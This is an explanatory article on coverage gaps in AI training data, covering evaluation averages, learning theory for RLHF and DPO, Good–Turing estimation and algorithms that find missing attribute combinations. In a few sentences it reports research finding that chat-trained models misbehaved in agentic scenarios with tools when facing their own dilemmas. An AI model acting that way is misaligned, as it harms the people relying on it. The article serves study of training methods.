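# Finding what an AI system was never trained to handle, and why feedback misses it

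## What a coverage gap is and why average scores hide it

A developer trains a language model to behave well in conversation, then gives it an email account, some files and a job. The model starts work even though hardly any of the examples of good behaviour in its training involved doing a job.

A coverage gap is a kind of input that a system receives in use but that is absent, or nearly absent, from the data for a given stage of its training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a coverage gap because their safety training was almost all chat. Coverage gaps occur throughout machine learning, in chest X-ray classifiers as well as chatbots. They can also appear when people start using a system for something new, even if the data hasn't changed.

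A model will still answer questions about things its training data didn't cover. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained a language model from scratch on text filtered to what American children learn by the end of fifth grade. When asked what gravity is, the model sensibly described a force that pulls everything down, but when asked what Schrödinger's cat is (a thought experiment in quantum mechanics), it answered "a cat with two faces". Both answers are short and grammatical, so a reader can't tell from their form which one is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, describe such failures as silent, meaning that the model gives a fluent but wrong answer when it would have been better to admit ignorance.

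### Distributions, slices and thresholds

The training distribution is the mix of inputs in a training stage, and each stage has its own. The deployment distribution is the mix that the system receives in real use. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training distribution, but "unlike" is hard to define. Wang and colleagues suggest treating an input as out-of-distribution when its probability under a stage's data falls below a chosen threshold, or when it lies outside an estimate of the region that the data occupies. Both tests need the data or a fair sample of it, and developers of commercial models often publish neither. Even with a published corpus, it is hard to show that an input is unlike the data if the corpus covers much of the web, because it will contain a little of nearly everything. Researchers can get around this by building an unambiguous case. In *At the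 Edge of Understanding* (2026), a small model learns only from stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and is tested on stories of the same kind with typing errors added.

A slice is a describable subset of inputs, such as one language or one type of task. *Domino* (2022), a paper on systematic errors in classifiers, also requires that a slice capture a concept familiar to a domain expert, such as X-rays that show a collapsed lung but no chest drain. This requirement is practical because people have to be able to describe a kind of input before they can collect more of it.

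How little data is too little? Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, in *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI*, make it a matter of counting. Take a group g and a dataset D, count the records in D that belong to g, and compare the count with a threshold τ:

g is uncovered if |g ∩ D| < τ

The rule puts a domain with no examples in the same class as a domain with only a few, although the two differ for many purposes. When a domain has a few examples, a developer can repeat them or give them more weight, and can hold some back to measure how well the model does on that domain. None of this is possible when a domain has no examples, and the gap is easy to overlook because a table of the data has no row for it.

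Whether coverage counts as thin depends on where someone sets the threshold τ. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on an open language model from Switzerland, describes part of the model's training text as thin on long conversations, with about 30,000 of 3.7 million examples, under one per cent, having three or more turns. Yet the team added only 5,000 examples for each variety of Romansh, a Swiss language, to help the model keep the varieties apart, so 30,000 is few only in relation to a skill as broad as conversation.

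### How a domain drops out between training stages

A language model goes through several rounds of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical sequence for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller set of 100 billion tokens that leans towards code, mathematics and general knowledge questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

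The preference stage developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its scores serve as the reward, so it is called a reward model, or a preference model in some sources. A feedback signal is any judgement of outputs that developers use to train or monitor a model, including ratings, preferences and rewards. The judgement can come from a person or an automated system. For the preference data of Apertus 1.5, another language model scored responses from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following.

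Feedback exists only where a model produced an output and something judged it, so a training stage whose prompts include no tool use yields no feedback on tool use. Reward models also have their own training distributions, and may be unreliable on the same inputs as the model they score. Kutasov and colleagues found that a preference model did badly at picking out good behaviour in scenarios with tools, and they suspect a gap in its own training was the reason.

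Each training stage has its own dataset, so a domain can be present in one stage and missing from the next. Supervised fine-tuning for Apertus 1.5 covered images, speech and tool use. The reinforcement learning stage kept images but dropped speech, and it also dropped the tool-use prompts because the servers hosting the tools had become a bottleneck. The preference stage had no images, audio or long documents. Wang and colleagues point out that a gap in only some stages changes how a failure should be diagnosed. For example, a model may have learned a programming language in pretraining but still fail on a coding request in an odd format. If it fails because fine-tuning never included instructions in that format, training on more code would be the wrong remedy.

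How much an omission costs seems to depend on what the model could do beforehand. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, took a pretrained model and varied the shares of five kinds of logic problem in its midtraining. In a run that gave no share to two of them, accuracy on counterfactual reasoning fell from 83.6% to 45.6%, and accuracy on invented mathematical operations from 60.4% to 33.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set then brought the two to 85.6% and 94.0%. (Xu and Zheng caution, on the strength of a control run on ordinary educational text, that general drift is mixed up in the fall.)

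LittleLearner did not recover in this way. Reinforcement learning on mathematics from all grades helped it within the elementary curriculum. Beyond fifth grade, the gain was modest and no larger than the gain from training on elementary problems alone. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier fine-tuning examples were all elementary. Still, the two studies together most likely mean that later training stages restore an ability much more easily than they create one.

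### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time on familiar inputs and 40% of the time in one particular domain, which makes up 2% of real use and 0% of the test set. The test reports 95%. The true figure, across everything people use the model for, is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.1% + 0.8% = 93.9%

A shortfall of 1.1 points is easy to attribute to chance, and the cause doesn't show up in the test items because none of them come from the domain. The domain makes up 2% of use but accounts for 1.2 of the 6.1 errors in every hundred uses, or about 20% of all errors.

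Including the domain in the test in its true proportion would help only a little. Of 1,000 items, 20 would come from the domain, and the model would get about 12 of those wrong. The overall score would drop by the same 1.1 points, compared with a standard error of about 0.7. Scoring the 20 items separately would reveal the gap, since 40% is clearly different from 95% even on so small a sample, but someone would need to have thought to check that domain beforehand. The average falls by the domain's share of use multiplied by the drop in accuracy, so a rare domain barely affects it, no matter how serious the mistakes are.

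An average score can even improve when a test includes fewer of the cases a system handles badly. Shahbazi and colleagues report results for a ready-made face-analysis program that labelled people as male or female in two sets of 3,000 photographs. The program's accuracy was 93.6% on the set with 200 women and 96.5% on the set with only 20. Its precision on women, the share of people it labelled female who really were, fell from 52% to 8%. These figures imply that the program missed more than half of the women and mislabelled about 3% of the men in both sets. Its accuracy rose because the second set contained fewer women, the group it mislabelled most often.

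Real test sets can also omit a concept entirely. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) examines ten common benchmarks and finds 314 concepts, 1% of those it tracks, that appear in none of them. These concepts may account for more or less than 1% of actual use, and some may hardly matter. Tests can also miss the same things the training data missed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. When a benchmark does span many subdomains, it also matters how evenly performance spreads across them. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures this for 19 language model benchmarks and finds that the uneven ones are more likely to overstate broad competence.

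### When the model's own confidence gives no warning

If a model is unsure of its answers in the neglected 2%, a developer can sometimes find the gap by collecting low-confidence answers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use "known unknowns" for inputs on which a model is wrong with low confidence, and "unknown unknowns" for inputs on which it is wrong with high confidence.

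Their example is a classifier trained on images in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two animals perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The nose and whiskers in the image are enough to identify the dog, but the classifier could fit its training data without using them. A standard way of choosing new data is to send the least confident cases to a human for labelling, but this will miss the white dogs every time. Finding them requires someone to check confident answers against the truth.

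### A gap is not yet a failure

Models often do well on inputs that a training stage never included, by generalising from what they learned on other inputs. Xu and colleagues report one case where this worked and one where it didn't, both in the Apertus 1.5 models. Preference training did not use thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, yet scores in that mode rose by an average of 4.2 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The first round of supervised fine-tuning used sequences of no more than 16,384 tokens. After it, the smaller model's score on a long-input benchmark, at 262,144 tokens, fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short inputs stayed the same. Someone reading an inventory of the training data could have found both omissions, but could not have told which one would do damage.

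Whether a model can handle a task depends partly on how far the task is from its training data. Larger versions of LittleLearner did somewhat better than small ones on sixth- and seventh-grade mathematics, which still overlaps with elementary arithmetic, but no better on eighth-grade problems. However, this distance is hard to judge from outside. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ordinary chats, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, greatly reduced misbehaviour in scenarios where the model had tools and faced its own dilemma.

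Models also fail where there is no coverage gap. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice purely by results, as a coherent subgroup whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin. Such a slice may have plenty of data. In one of Xu and Zheng's runs, constraint puzzles made up 32.3% of the five-domain mix, the largest share, but accuracy on them after midtraining was 15.8% because they were hard for that model.

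Finding a gap and showing harm are therefore separate steps. The first compares the data with the use, and the second needs a measurement of how the model does on the slice, preferably beside a model that had the missing data. Different kinds of evidence bear on them:

- Theory can answer what a learner could achieve with no data in some region, and under which assumptions.
- Counts of the data can answer whether a combination of attributes, a language, a topic or a style of wording is missing, provided that someone has the dataset and knows what to count.
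- Measurements inside the trained model can answer whether an input looks unfamiliar to it, which is useful when the training data is secret.
- Searches for errors can answer where the model is wrong, including where it is wrong and confident.
- Records of user feedback can answer which problems people noticed and took the trouble to report.
- Accident investigations can answer whether a gap contributed to harm in the world, though only afterwards.
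- Training experiments can answer whether adding the missing data changes the model's behaviour, and so come closest to establishing a cause.

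## What theory says about inputs with no training data

The classifier that labelled a white dog as a cat could have used the nose and whiskers instead of colour. Both rules label every training image correctly, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and a person checking those labels would give both rules the same marks. The two rules label white dogs and black cats differently, but the training set contains neither.

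The argument holds for any learner. Let f and g be two rules and S the set of training inputs:

if f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f and g have the same loss on S

Rules that give the same outputs on S also receive the same ratings and rewards there, because this feedback depends only on those outputs. Another million pictures of black dogs wouldn't help tell the rules apart. The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others, determines which one it learns. This bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that deductive logic alone "does not force any relationship between the seen and unseen data".

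Ten unseen inputs with yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all consistent with the training data. Every learner gets an average of five out of ten right across those 1,024 sets. The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a version in which every learner does poorly on some task that another learner gets entirely right.

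Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The count assumes that all 1,024 possibilities are equally likely, but in the real world they aren't. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* accepts that machines often learn well, but notes that people usually defend an inductive bias by pointing to earlier cases where it worked. That defence is weakest for a coverage gap, because the earlier cases come from domains where somebody had data to check against.

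Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, work through the same problem for a model that learns from judged responses. A reference model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge marks each one acceptable or unacceptable, and the learner must then pick an acceptable response to a new prompt. In one of their examples, every prompt has a numbered list of possible responses. Those up to a hidden cut-off are acceptable and the rest are not. The cut-off varies at random from prompt to prompt, and the reference model only ever produces the two responses on either side of it. A reward model fitted to earlier prompts has nothing to go on when a new prompt arrives, and it misjudges about half of the responses. (The paper gives the error as at least one half. A reward model that always accepts the first response on the list and rejects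 the last does very slightly better: with 101 possible responses, it is wrong 49.5% of the time.)

Yet the task is easy for anyone who knows how the list is ordered. They can draw enough responses to the new prompt that at least one is almost certainly acceptable, then choose the one with the lowest number. This method needs no training data because it relies entirely on the assumption about the ordering.

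Hanneke and colleagues also prove when a finite amount of feedback is enough. Suppose that, for a set of comparisons, each between two responses to a prompt, the reward functions under consideration allow every possible pattern of winners. Then the results of some comparisons give no information about the others. The size of the largest such set is the "alignment dimension", and learning from a finite sample is possible only if this dimension is finite. Even then, the guarantee applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts, and it allows a small share of failures. A system could fail on every prompt in a domain that makes up less than that share and still meet the guarantee.

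### How sampling weights each prompt

In reinforcement learning, the effect of leaving out a prompt is visible in the formula that training maximises. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give the usual objective for RLHF. Written as a sum over prompts, it is

J(π) = Σ ρ(x) × [average reward on x − β × KL on x]

Here π is the policy, meaning the model's probability for each response to each prompt, and ρ(x) is the probability of sampling prompt x. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. β sets how heavily training penalises that movement.

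Training changes the weights in the direction that raises J. That direction is also a sum over prompts, with each prompt's contribution multiplied by ρ(x). Suppose tool use makes up 0.1% of the prompts and chat the rest. A change that raises the average reward on chat by 0.01 and lowers it on tool use from 1 to 0 raises J by 0.00999 − 0.001, or about 0.009, so training favours it. If tool use has a share of zero, the drop in its reward doesn't enter the sum at all.

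The penalty for drifting from the model's old behaviour gives each prompt the same weight as the reward does. Training therefore neither rewards good behaviour nor penalises drift on a prompt it never samples.

The model's response to such a prompt can still change, because all prompts share one set of weights and an update made for chat also alters the responses to everything else. This is how Kutasov and colleagues' chat examples could improve behaviour with tools. But the objective doesn't measure whether such a side effect is good or bad.

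If a type of prompt is rare in the training data rather than absent, feedback can still teach a system to handle it, but slowly. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper whose experiments are only planned, considers two possible worlds whose correct rewards differ on a share α of prompts. Of n prompts drawn at random, only about n × α can help to tell the worlds apart. At α = 0.1%, that is about ten prompts in 10,000. If developers can flag prompts of the rare type, they can put all their labelling effort there, which is the main reason to look for a gap before collecting more data.

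### The coverage coefficient

Most theory on this subject measures coverage with a ratio of probabilities:

coverage ratio = (how often the model gives the response) / (how often the data contains it)

Suppose response A makes up 99% of the data and response B makes up 1%, and the trained model gives each half the time. The ratio of B's frequency in the model's output to its frequency in the data is 50. If B were missing from the data, the ratio would be infinite.

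A coverage coefficient summarizes these ratios in one number, and papers define it differently. Song and colleagues take the largest ratio, here 50. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the ratio over the responses the model gives, which comes to about 25. A third version takes the square root of that average, about 5. All three grow as coverage gets worse, but a coefficient of 25 in one paper can describe the same situation as 5 in another.

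The coefficient limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on the policy's own outputs than on the data. If B is rare in the data, a reward model may be badly wrong about B and still look accurate there. But if the policy gives B half the time, the error affects half of its outputs.

### When the data lacks a response

Song and colleagues use coverage to compare two ways of learning from preferences. Online RLHF fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then trains the language model on new responses it generates during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers had often treated the two methods as equivalent in theory because both derive from the same objective.

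Their guarantees turn out to need different conditions. DPO needs global coverage, which means that the ratio stays below some constant C for every possible policy:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C, for every policy π, every response y and every prompt x with ρ(x) > 0

where π_ref is the reference model, which also wrote the responses in the data. For online RLHF, it is enough that the ratio stays below a constant for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is local, or KL-ball, coverage.

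Global coverage is a very strong condition. Huang and colleagues note that a language model's final layer gives every response a nonzero probability, so a constant C always exists. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and the reference model must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−500 or less. A policy that always gave that response would have a ratio of at least 10^500, so C must be at least that large. DPO's guarantee limits its shortfall from the best policy to an amount proportional to C, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

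A counterexample with three responses shows most clearly why DPO needs so much. Song and colleagues prove it in general terms, and the numbers here are only an illustration.

1. There is a single prompt with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first and second half the time each and never gives the third.
2. The best policy under the objective never gives the third either, because any probability there makes the KL divergence infinite. Its probabilities for the first two therefore add up to 1.
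3. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies one: the reward of a response is β × log(π/π_ref), plus a constant. Suppose this implied reward is 0.01 too low for both the first and the second response. The mean squared error on the reference model's responses is then 0.0001, which is excellent.
4. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. They now add up to 0.905.
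5. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the third response gets the remaining 9.5%.
6. The KL divergence is now infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

The comparisons can't reveal the mistake, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the two responses in a pair. Lowering both rewards by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so the flawed policy and the best policy have exactly the same loss, like the two rules for telling dogs from cats. If the error were 0.23 instead of 0.01, the policy would put about 90% of the probability on the third response, and the loss would still be the same.

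Online RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on responses the model has just written. If the model starts to give the third response, that response appears in the sample and incurs an enormous penalty. If the reward model's scores never exceed R′ in size, the reward can't outweigh that penalty, and the final policy's KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. Developers routinely clip or rescale rewards, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that online RLHF would fail on the same example if scores were unlimited. They need local coverage as a separate assumption because a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have a very large ratio for some response.

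This protection keeps the model away from the third response without testing whether it is good. Even if people would like that response most, neither method would have any evidence of it.

Song and colleagues tested this explanation by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on responses newly generated by the model. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarised posts, its win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its KL divergence fell from about 69 to 49. The hybrid still did worse than full online RLHF, so coverage probably explains only part of the difference.

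They also ran a small simulation and found that how well a model handled unseen responses depended on whether the responses shared features. The first version had 100 responses, each with 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The comparisons covered only 50 of them, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and online training still made the best response more likely, because what they had learned about the features carried over. The second version had 500 unrelated responses, with comparisons for half. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, though it had no information about their rewards, which could be arbitrarily bad. A real language model lies somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell from theory alone where a given domain falls.

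### When the data lacks a prompt

All of these results concern missing responses to prompts drawn from a fixed distribution ρ, and the coverage conditions apply only where ρ(x) is above zero. A model could therefore satisfy global coverage with a reasonable C even if its training contained no prompts about tool use.

The difference matters because training can repair a shortage of responses by itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that when a model learns from comparisons of its own latest responses, in large enough batches, each update improves the coverage for the next. Huang and colleagues prove a related result, that a policy whose value is closer to the best policy's also covers that policy better. (With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in their bound is about 500 million, so the bound is informative only for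 policies that are already extremely close to the best.) However, writing more responses to the same prompts never produces a new prompt, so someone has to add any that are missing.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do let the prompts differ. People label responses to prompts from one distribution, ρ_label, and the finished model faces prompts from another, ρ. The question is how far the average score from the reward model can be from the average true reward in use. Their answer is

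error in use ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the labelled distribution)

where C is the square-root version of the coverage coefficient, applied to prompts and responses together. They then show that C is at most C_prompt × C_policy. The first factor depends only on how the prompts differ, and the second on how far the policy has moved from the model that wrote the labelled responses.

In one example, only the prompts differ between the labelled data and real use. Labelled prompts are 99% chat and 1% tool use, while real use is half and half. C_prompt is then √(0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01), or about 5.0. If the reward model is exactly right on chat and overrates every tool-use response by 0.5, its root mean squared error on the labelled distribution is 0.05. The bound is therefore 0.25, and the actual error in use is also 0.25.

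If tool use falls to 0.01% of the labelled prompts and everything else stays the same, the error in use is still 0.25. But the root mean squared error on the labelled distribution falls to 0.005, so the reward model looks ten times better when tested on that distribution, and C_prompt rises to 50. With no tool-use prompts at all, the measured error is zero and the coefficient is infinite. The bound covers domains with few labelled prompts, but it doesn't apply to a domain with none, because Tang and colleagues assume that every prompt in use has some chance of being labelled.

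Splitting the coefficient is still useful for diagnosis. A developer can label fresh responses from the current model if C_policy is the large factor, but needs labels on new prompts if C_prompt is. A related bound from Tang and colleagues addresses how to spend a fixed budget when estimating how well a policy does. If every response uses the same amount of the budget, the bound favours one response to each of many prompts over several responses to each of a few. If reading a new prompt uses eight times as much as writing another response, the best number rises to about four responses per prompt. These recommendations come from upper bounds, and the paper does not test them. A developer also usually can't compute the main bound, because the true reward is unknown and only people's choices between responses are visible.

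### What pretraining has to supply

Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do. If a model never writes a correct answer to some kind of problem, training has no correct answer to reward and make more likely.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for Best-of-N, a simpler method in which the model writes N answers and a scorer keeps the best. If the model gives a correct answer with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 10% with 100 tries and 95% with 3,000. If p is 0, the chance is zero for any number of tries.

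Their measure of whether N tries will be enough is the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the chance that (probability in the data) / (probability under the model) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of prompt-response pairs drawn from the data for which the model gives the response at most 1/N as often as the data does. A low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N succeeds if and only if this value is low when measured against good responses to a task. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, and they leave open what the minimum is.

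Under the "coverage principle", pretraining a model to predict the next token tends to give it good coverage of its data, and coverage can improve faster than the usual measure of prediction error. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the model fell steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted whether one of N answers would be right better than KL divergence did.

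A model can have good coverage on average but none for a particular response. Suppose a response has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and the training sample has 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the response never appears. If it doesn't, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Cov_N, though, is only 0.0001, because the failure affects one case in 10,000. Chen and colleagues call the lost probability "missing mass", and their proof accepts this loss. That is reasonable for predicting average performance, but good average performance doesn't help a user whose request falls in the missing mass.

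The principle also assumes that the pretraining data covers the later task. In the main analysis, prompts have the same distribution in both stages, and relaxing this would add a coefficient for the mismatch. So a model can gain coverage from its corpus through next-token prediction, but the theory gives no reason to expect coverage of something the corpus lacks. LittleLearner's modest gains from mathematics beyond fifth grade are consistent with this, although its pretraining data probably contained a little of this material. Chen and colleagues also point out that the coverage profile usually cannot be calculated directly, because it depends on the true probabilities behind the data.

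### Estimating how much a sample has missed

The total probability of everything unseen is easier to estimate than the probability of any one unseen thing. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (sample size)

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 requests by topic and finds 120 topics that occur only once. The estimated chance that the next request is on a topic that hasn't come up before is 120/10,000, or about 1.2%.

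This works because we can treat each request in turn as if it had arrived after the other 9,999. Its topic would be new only if no other request shared it, which is true for 120 of the 10,000 requests. The method requires no assumption about how many topics exist or how common they are, but it does require the requests to be independent draws from a stream that isn't changing. A log in which one person sends fifty messages about the same problem would therefore distort the count.

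The figure also depends on how narrow the topics are. If every distinct wording counts as a topic, nearly all requests are new, and if the only topics are "work" and "leisure", none are. The 1.2% could be one fairly common topic that the sample happened to miss, or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate gives the missed topics' combined share of requests, but it doesn't identify them or indicate how well the model would handle them.

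What the method shows about coverage gaps depends heavily on where the sample came from. When applied to training prompts, it estimates how often another prompt from the same source would be new. If that source was a chat service and the model now works as an agent, the estimate could be tiny even if most of the agent's tasks are unlike anything in training. When applied to a log of real requests, the method estimates what is missing from the log, and the developer still has to compare the log with the training data.

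Even a perfect log records only requests from people who use the system. Someone who doesn't speak a supported language, or who tried the system once and gave up, adds little or nothing to the count of topics seen once. Suppose such people would make 20% of all requests if the system worked for them, and half of their requests would be on new topics. The chance of a new topic would then be 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 11%, but the estimate from the log would still be 1.2%. A larger log from the same users wouldn't correct this error. Ratings can have a similar bias, because whether someone leaves a rating may depend on what the rating would have been (data "missing not at random"). To learn what non-users would ask, a developer has to sample them some other way, such as with a survey.

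## Counting the combinations a dataset lacks

If a developer has the dataset and can list the attributes that matter, a program can find the missing combinations by counting, whereas the Good–Turing estimate can't identify what a sample missed. Counting requires no model, so it can happen before training starts.

A dataset can include plenty of women and Hispanic people but hardly any Hispanic women, so counting one attribute at a time isn't enough. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) showed how to search through all the combinations and report only the most general ones that are missing.

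### Patterns and their counts

A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, each marked with an X. Its coverage is the number of rows that match it. Like any group, a pattern is uncovered if that number is below the threshold τ.

Asudeh and colleagues give an example with three unnamed yes/no attributes. To make it concrete, suppose each row is a training conversation and the attributes are whether the model has tools, whether the user writes in a language other than English, and whether the conversation is long. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the five rows are

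010, 001, 000, 011, 001

The first row is a short conversation without tools in a language other than English. The pattern 0X1 means long conversations without tools, and it matches three rows.

Each position in a pattern can be 0, 1 or X, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. With a threshold of one, nine of them are uncovered:

1XX, 1X0, 1X1, 10X, 11X, 100, 101, 110, 111

All nine uncovered patterns start with 1, because none of the conversations involve tools. If 1XX is uncovered, the other eight must be too. A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern that becomes covered if we replace any one of its fixed values with X. The only one here is 1XX. It is maximal because replacing its 1 gives XXX, which matches all five rows.

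The result depends heavily on the threshold. If we raise it from one to two, 15 patterns are uncovered, and four of them are maximal: 1XX, X00, X10 and X11.

### Searching the graph of patterns

If attribute i has cᵢ possible values, the number of patterns is

(c₁ + 1) × (c₂ + 1) × … × (c_d + 1)

With 15 yes/no attributes, there are 3^15, or about 14 million, patterns, because each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. The simplest method counts the rows that match each pattern, then compares the uncovered patterns in pairs to find the maximal ones. It didn't finish within the time limit in any of Asudeh and colleagues' tests.

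Their faster methods arrange the patterns in a graph with XXX at the top. Each step down fixes one more attribute, and a pattern's level is the number of attributes it fixes. Adding a condition can never increase the number of matching rows, so every pattern below an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, and every pattern above a covered pattern is also covered.

A search from the top can therefore stop whenever it reaches an uncovered pattern. In the example, it finds no rows for 1XX, so it doesn't count the eight patterns below. A search from the bottom starts with complete combinations such as 101 and adds their counts to get the counts above them (the count for 1XX is the count for 1X0 plus the count for 1X1). It stops when it reaches a covered pattern. Searching from the top is fast when the gaps are broad, and searching from the bottom is fast when they are narrow. Both are slow when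 most of the maximal patterns are in the middle of the graph.

A third algorithm, DeepDiver, avoids working through the graph level by level:

1. It follows a path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, for example from XXX to X0X to 10X.
2. It checks the patterns directly above. Since 1XX is also uncovered, it moves up to 1XX.
3. The only pattern above 1XX is XXX, which is covered, so 1XX is maximal.
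4. No pattern above or below 1XX can be maximal, so the algorithm skips all of them and continues elsewhere.

All three algorithms finished in under two minutes on a million Airbnb listings with up to 17 attributes. When Asudeh and colleagues limited the search to patterns with one or two fixed attributes, DeepDiver handled 35 attributes in about ten seconds.

No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the list of maximal patterns can itself be enormous. Take n rows and n yes/no attributes, where row i has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and set the threshold at n/2 + 1. Each pattern with a single 1 matches only one row, which gives n maximal uncovered patterns. A pattern with m zeros rules out m rows and matches the other n − m, so it first becomes uncovered when m is n/2. Every choice of n/2 positions for the zeros therefore gives another maximal pattern. The total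 is

n + C(n, n/2)

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n positions. With four attributes the total is 10, with 20 it is 184,776, and with 40 it is about 138 billion. Just writing out the list takes exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. (The paper states that the total is greater than 2^n. That is a slip, since 2^20 is about a million, but the growth is still exponential.)

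### What the counts found in criminal records

Asudeh and colleagues applied the method to records of 6,889 people that ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, had published while investigating racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. They used four attributes: sex, age group, race and marital status. They set the threshold at ten people, and each value on its own met it. But the method found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which involved only two attributes. One of these 19 was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two, both repeat offenders.

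To find out whether missing rows affect a model, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict reoffending from the same four attributes. The records included 100 Hispanic women. The researchers set 20 aside for testing and trained five versions of the tree, with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others. The version trained with none of them was right about fewer than half of the test group. Accuracy on this group improved as more were added, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

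They take the slowdown at 40 as support for a rule of thumb from survey research that a subgroup needs about 30 members. However, each of the 20 test cases accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, so chance could easily have moved the point where the gains slowed. The tree's only inputs were also demographic attributes, so a missing demographic group probably reduced its accuracy more than it usually would.

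They repeated the removal separately for women and men in the dataset's "other races" category. With no examples of the group in training, accuracy was 39% for the women and 59% for the men. Both groups had a count of zero, so the count can't explain the difference. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that the men resembled the remaining records more closely.

### Choosing which rows to add

A developer usually can't fill every gap. With a threshold of 50, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one of these had a single fixed attribute, and fewer than 40 had two. Asudeh and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a level and look for the smallest set of new rows that covers every pattern down to that level.

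One new row can match several patterns. In the example of the five conversations, the level-two patterns 10X, 11X, 1X0 and 1X1 have no match. Two new conversations are enough to cover all four, because 100 matches 10X and 1X0, and 111 matches 11X and 1X1. Adding only 100 would cover the maximal pattern 1XX but leave 11X and 1X1 empty, so the method has to work from all the uncovered patterns at the chosen level, not just the maximal ones.

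Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the combination matching the most unmatched patterns, until every pattern has a match. The resulting set may be larger than the smallest one, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. The method ensures only that each pattern is matched at least once, so if a pattern is 28 rows short of its threshold, the developer still has to collect 28 rows that match it.

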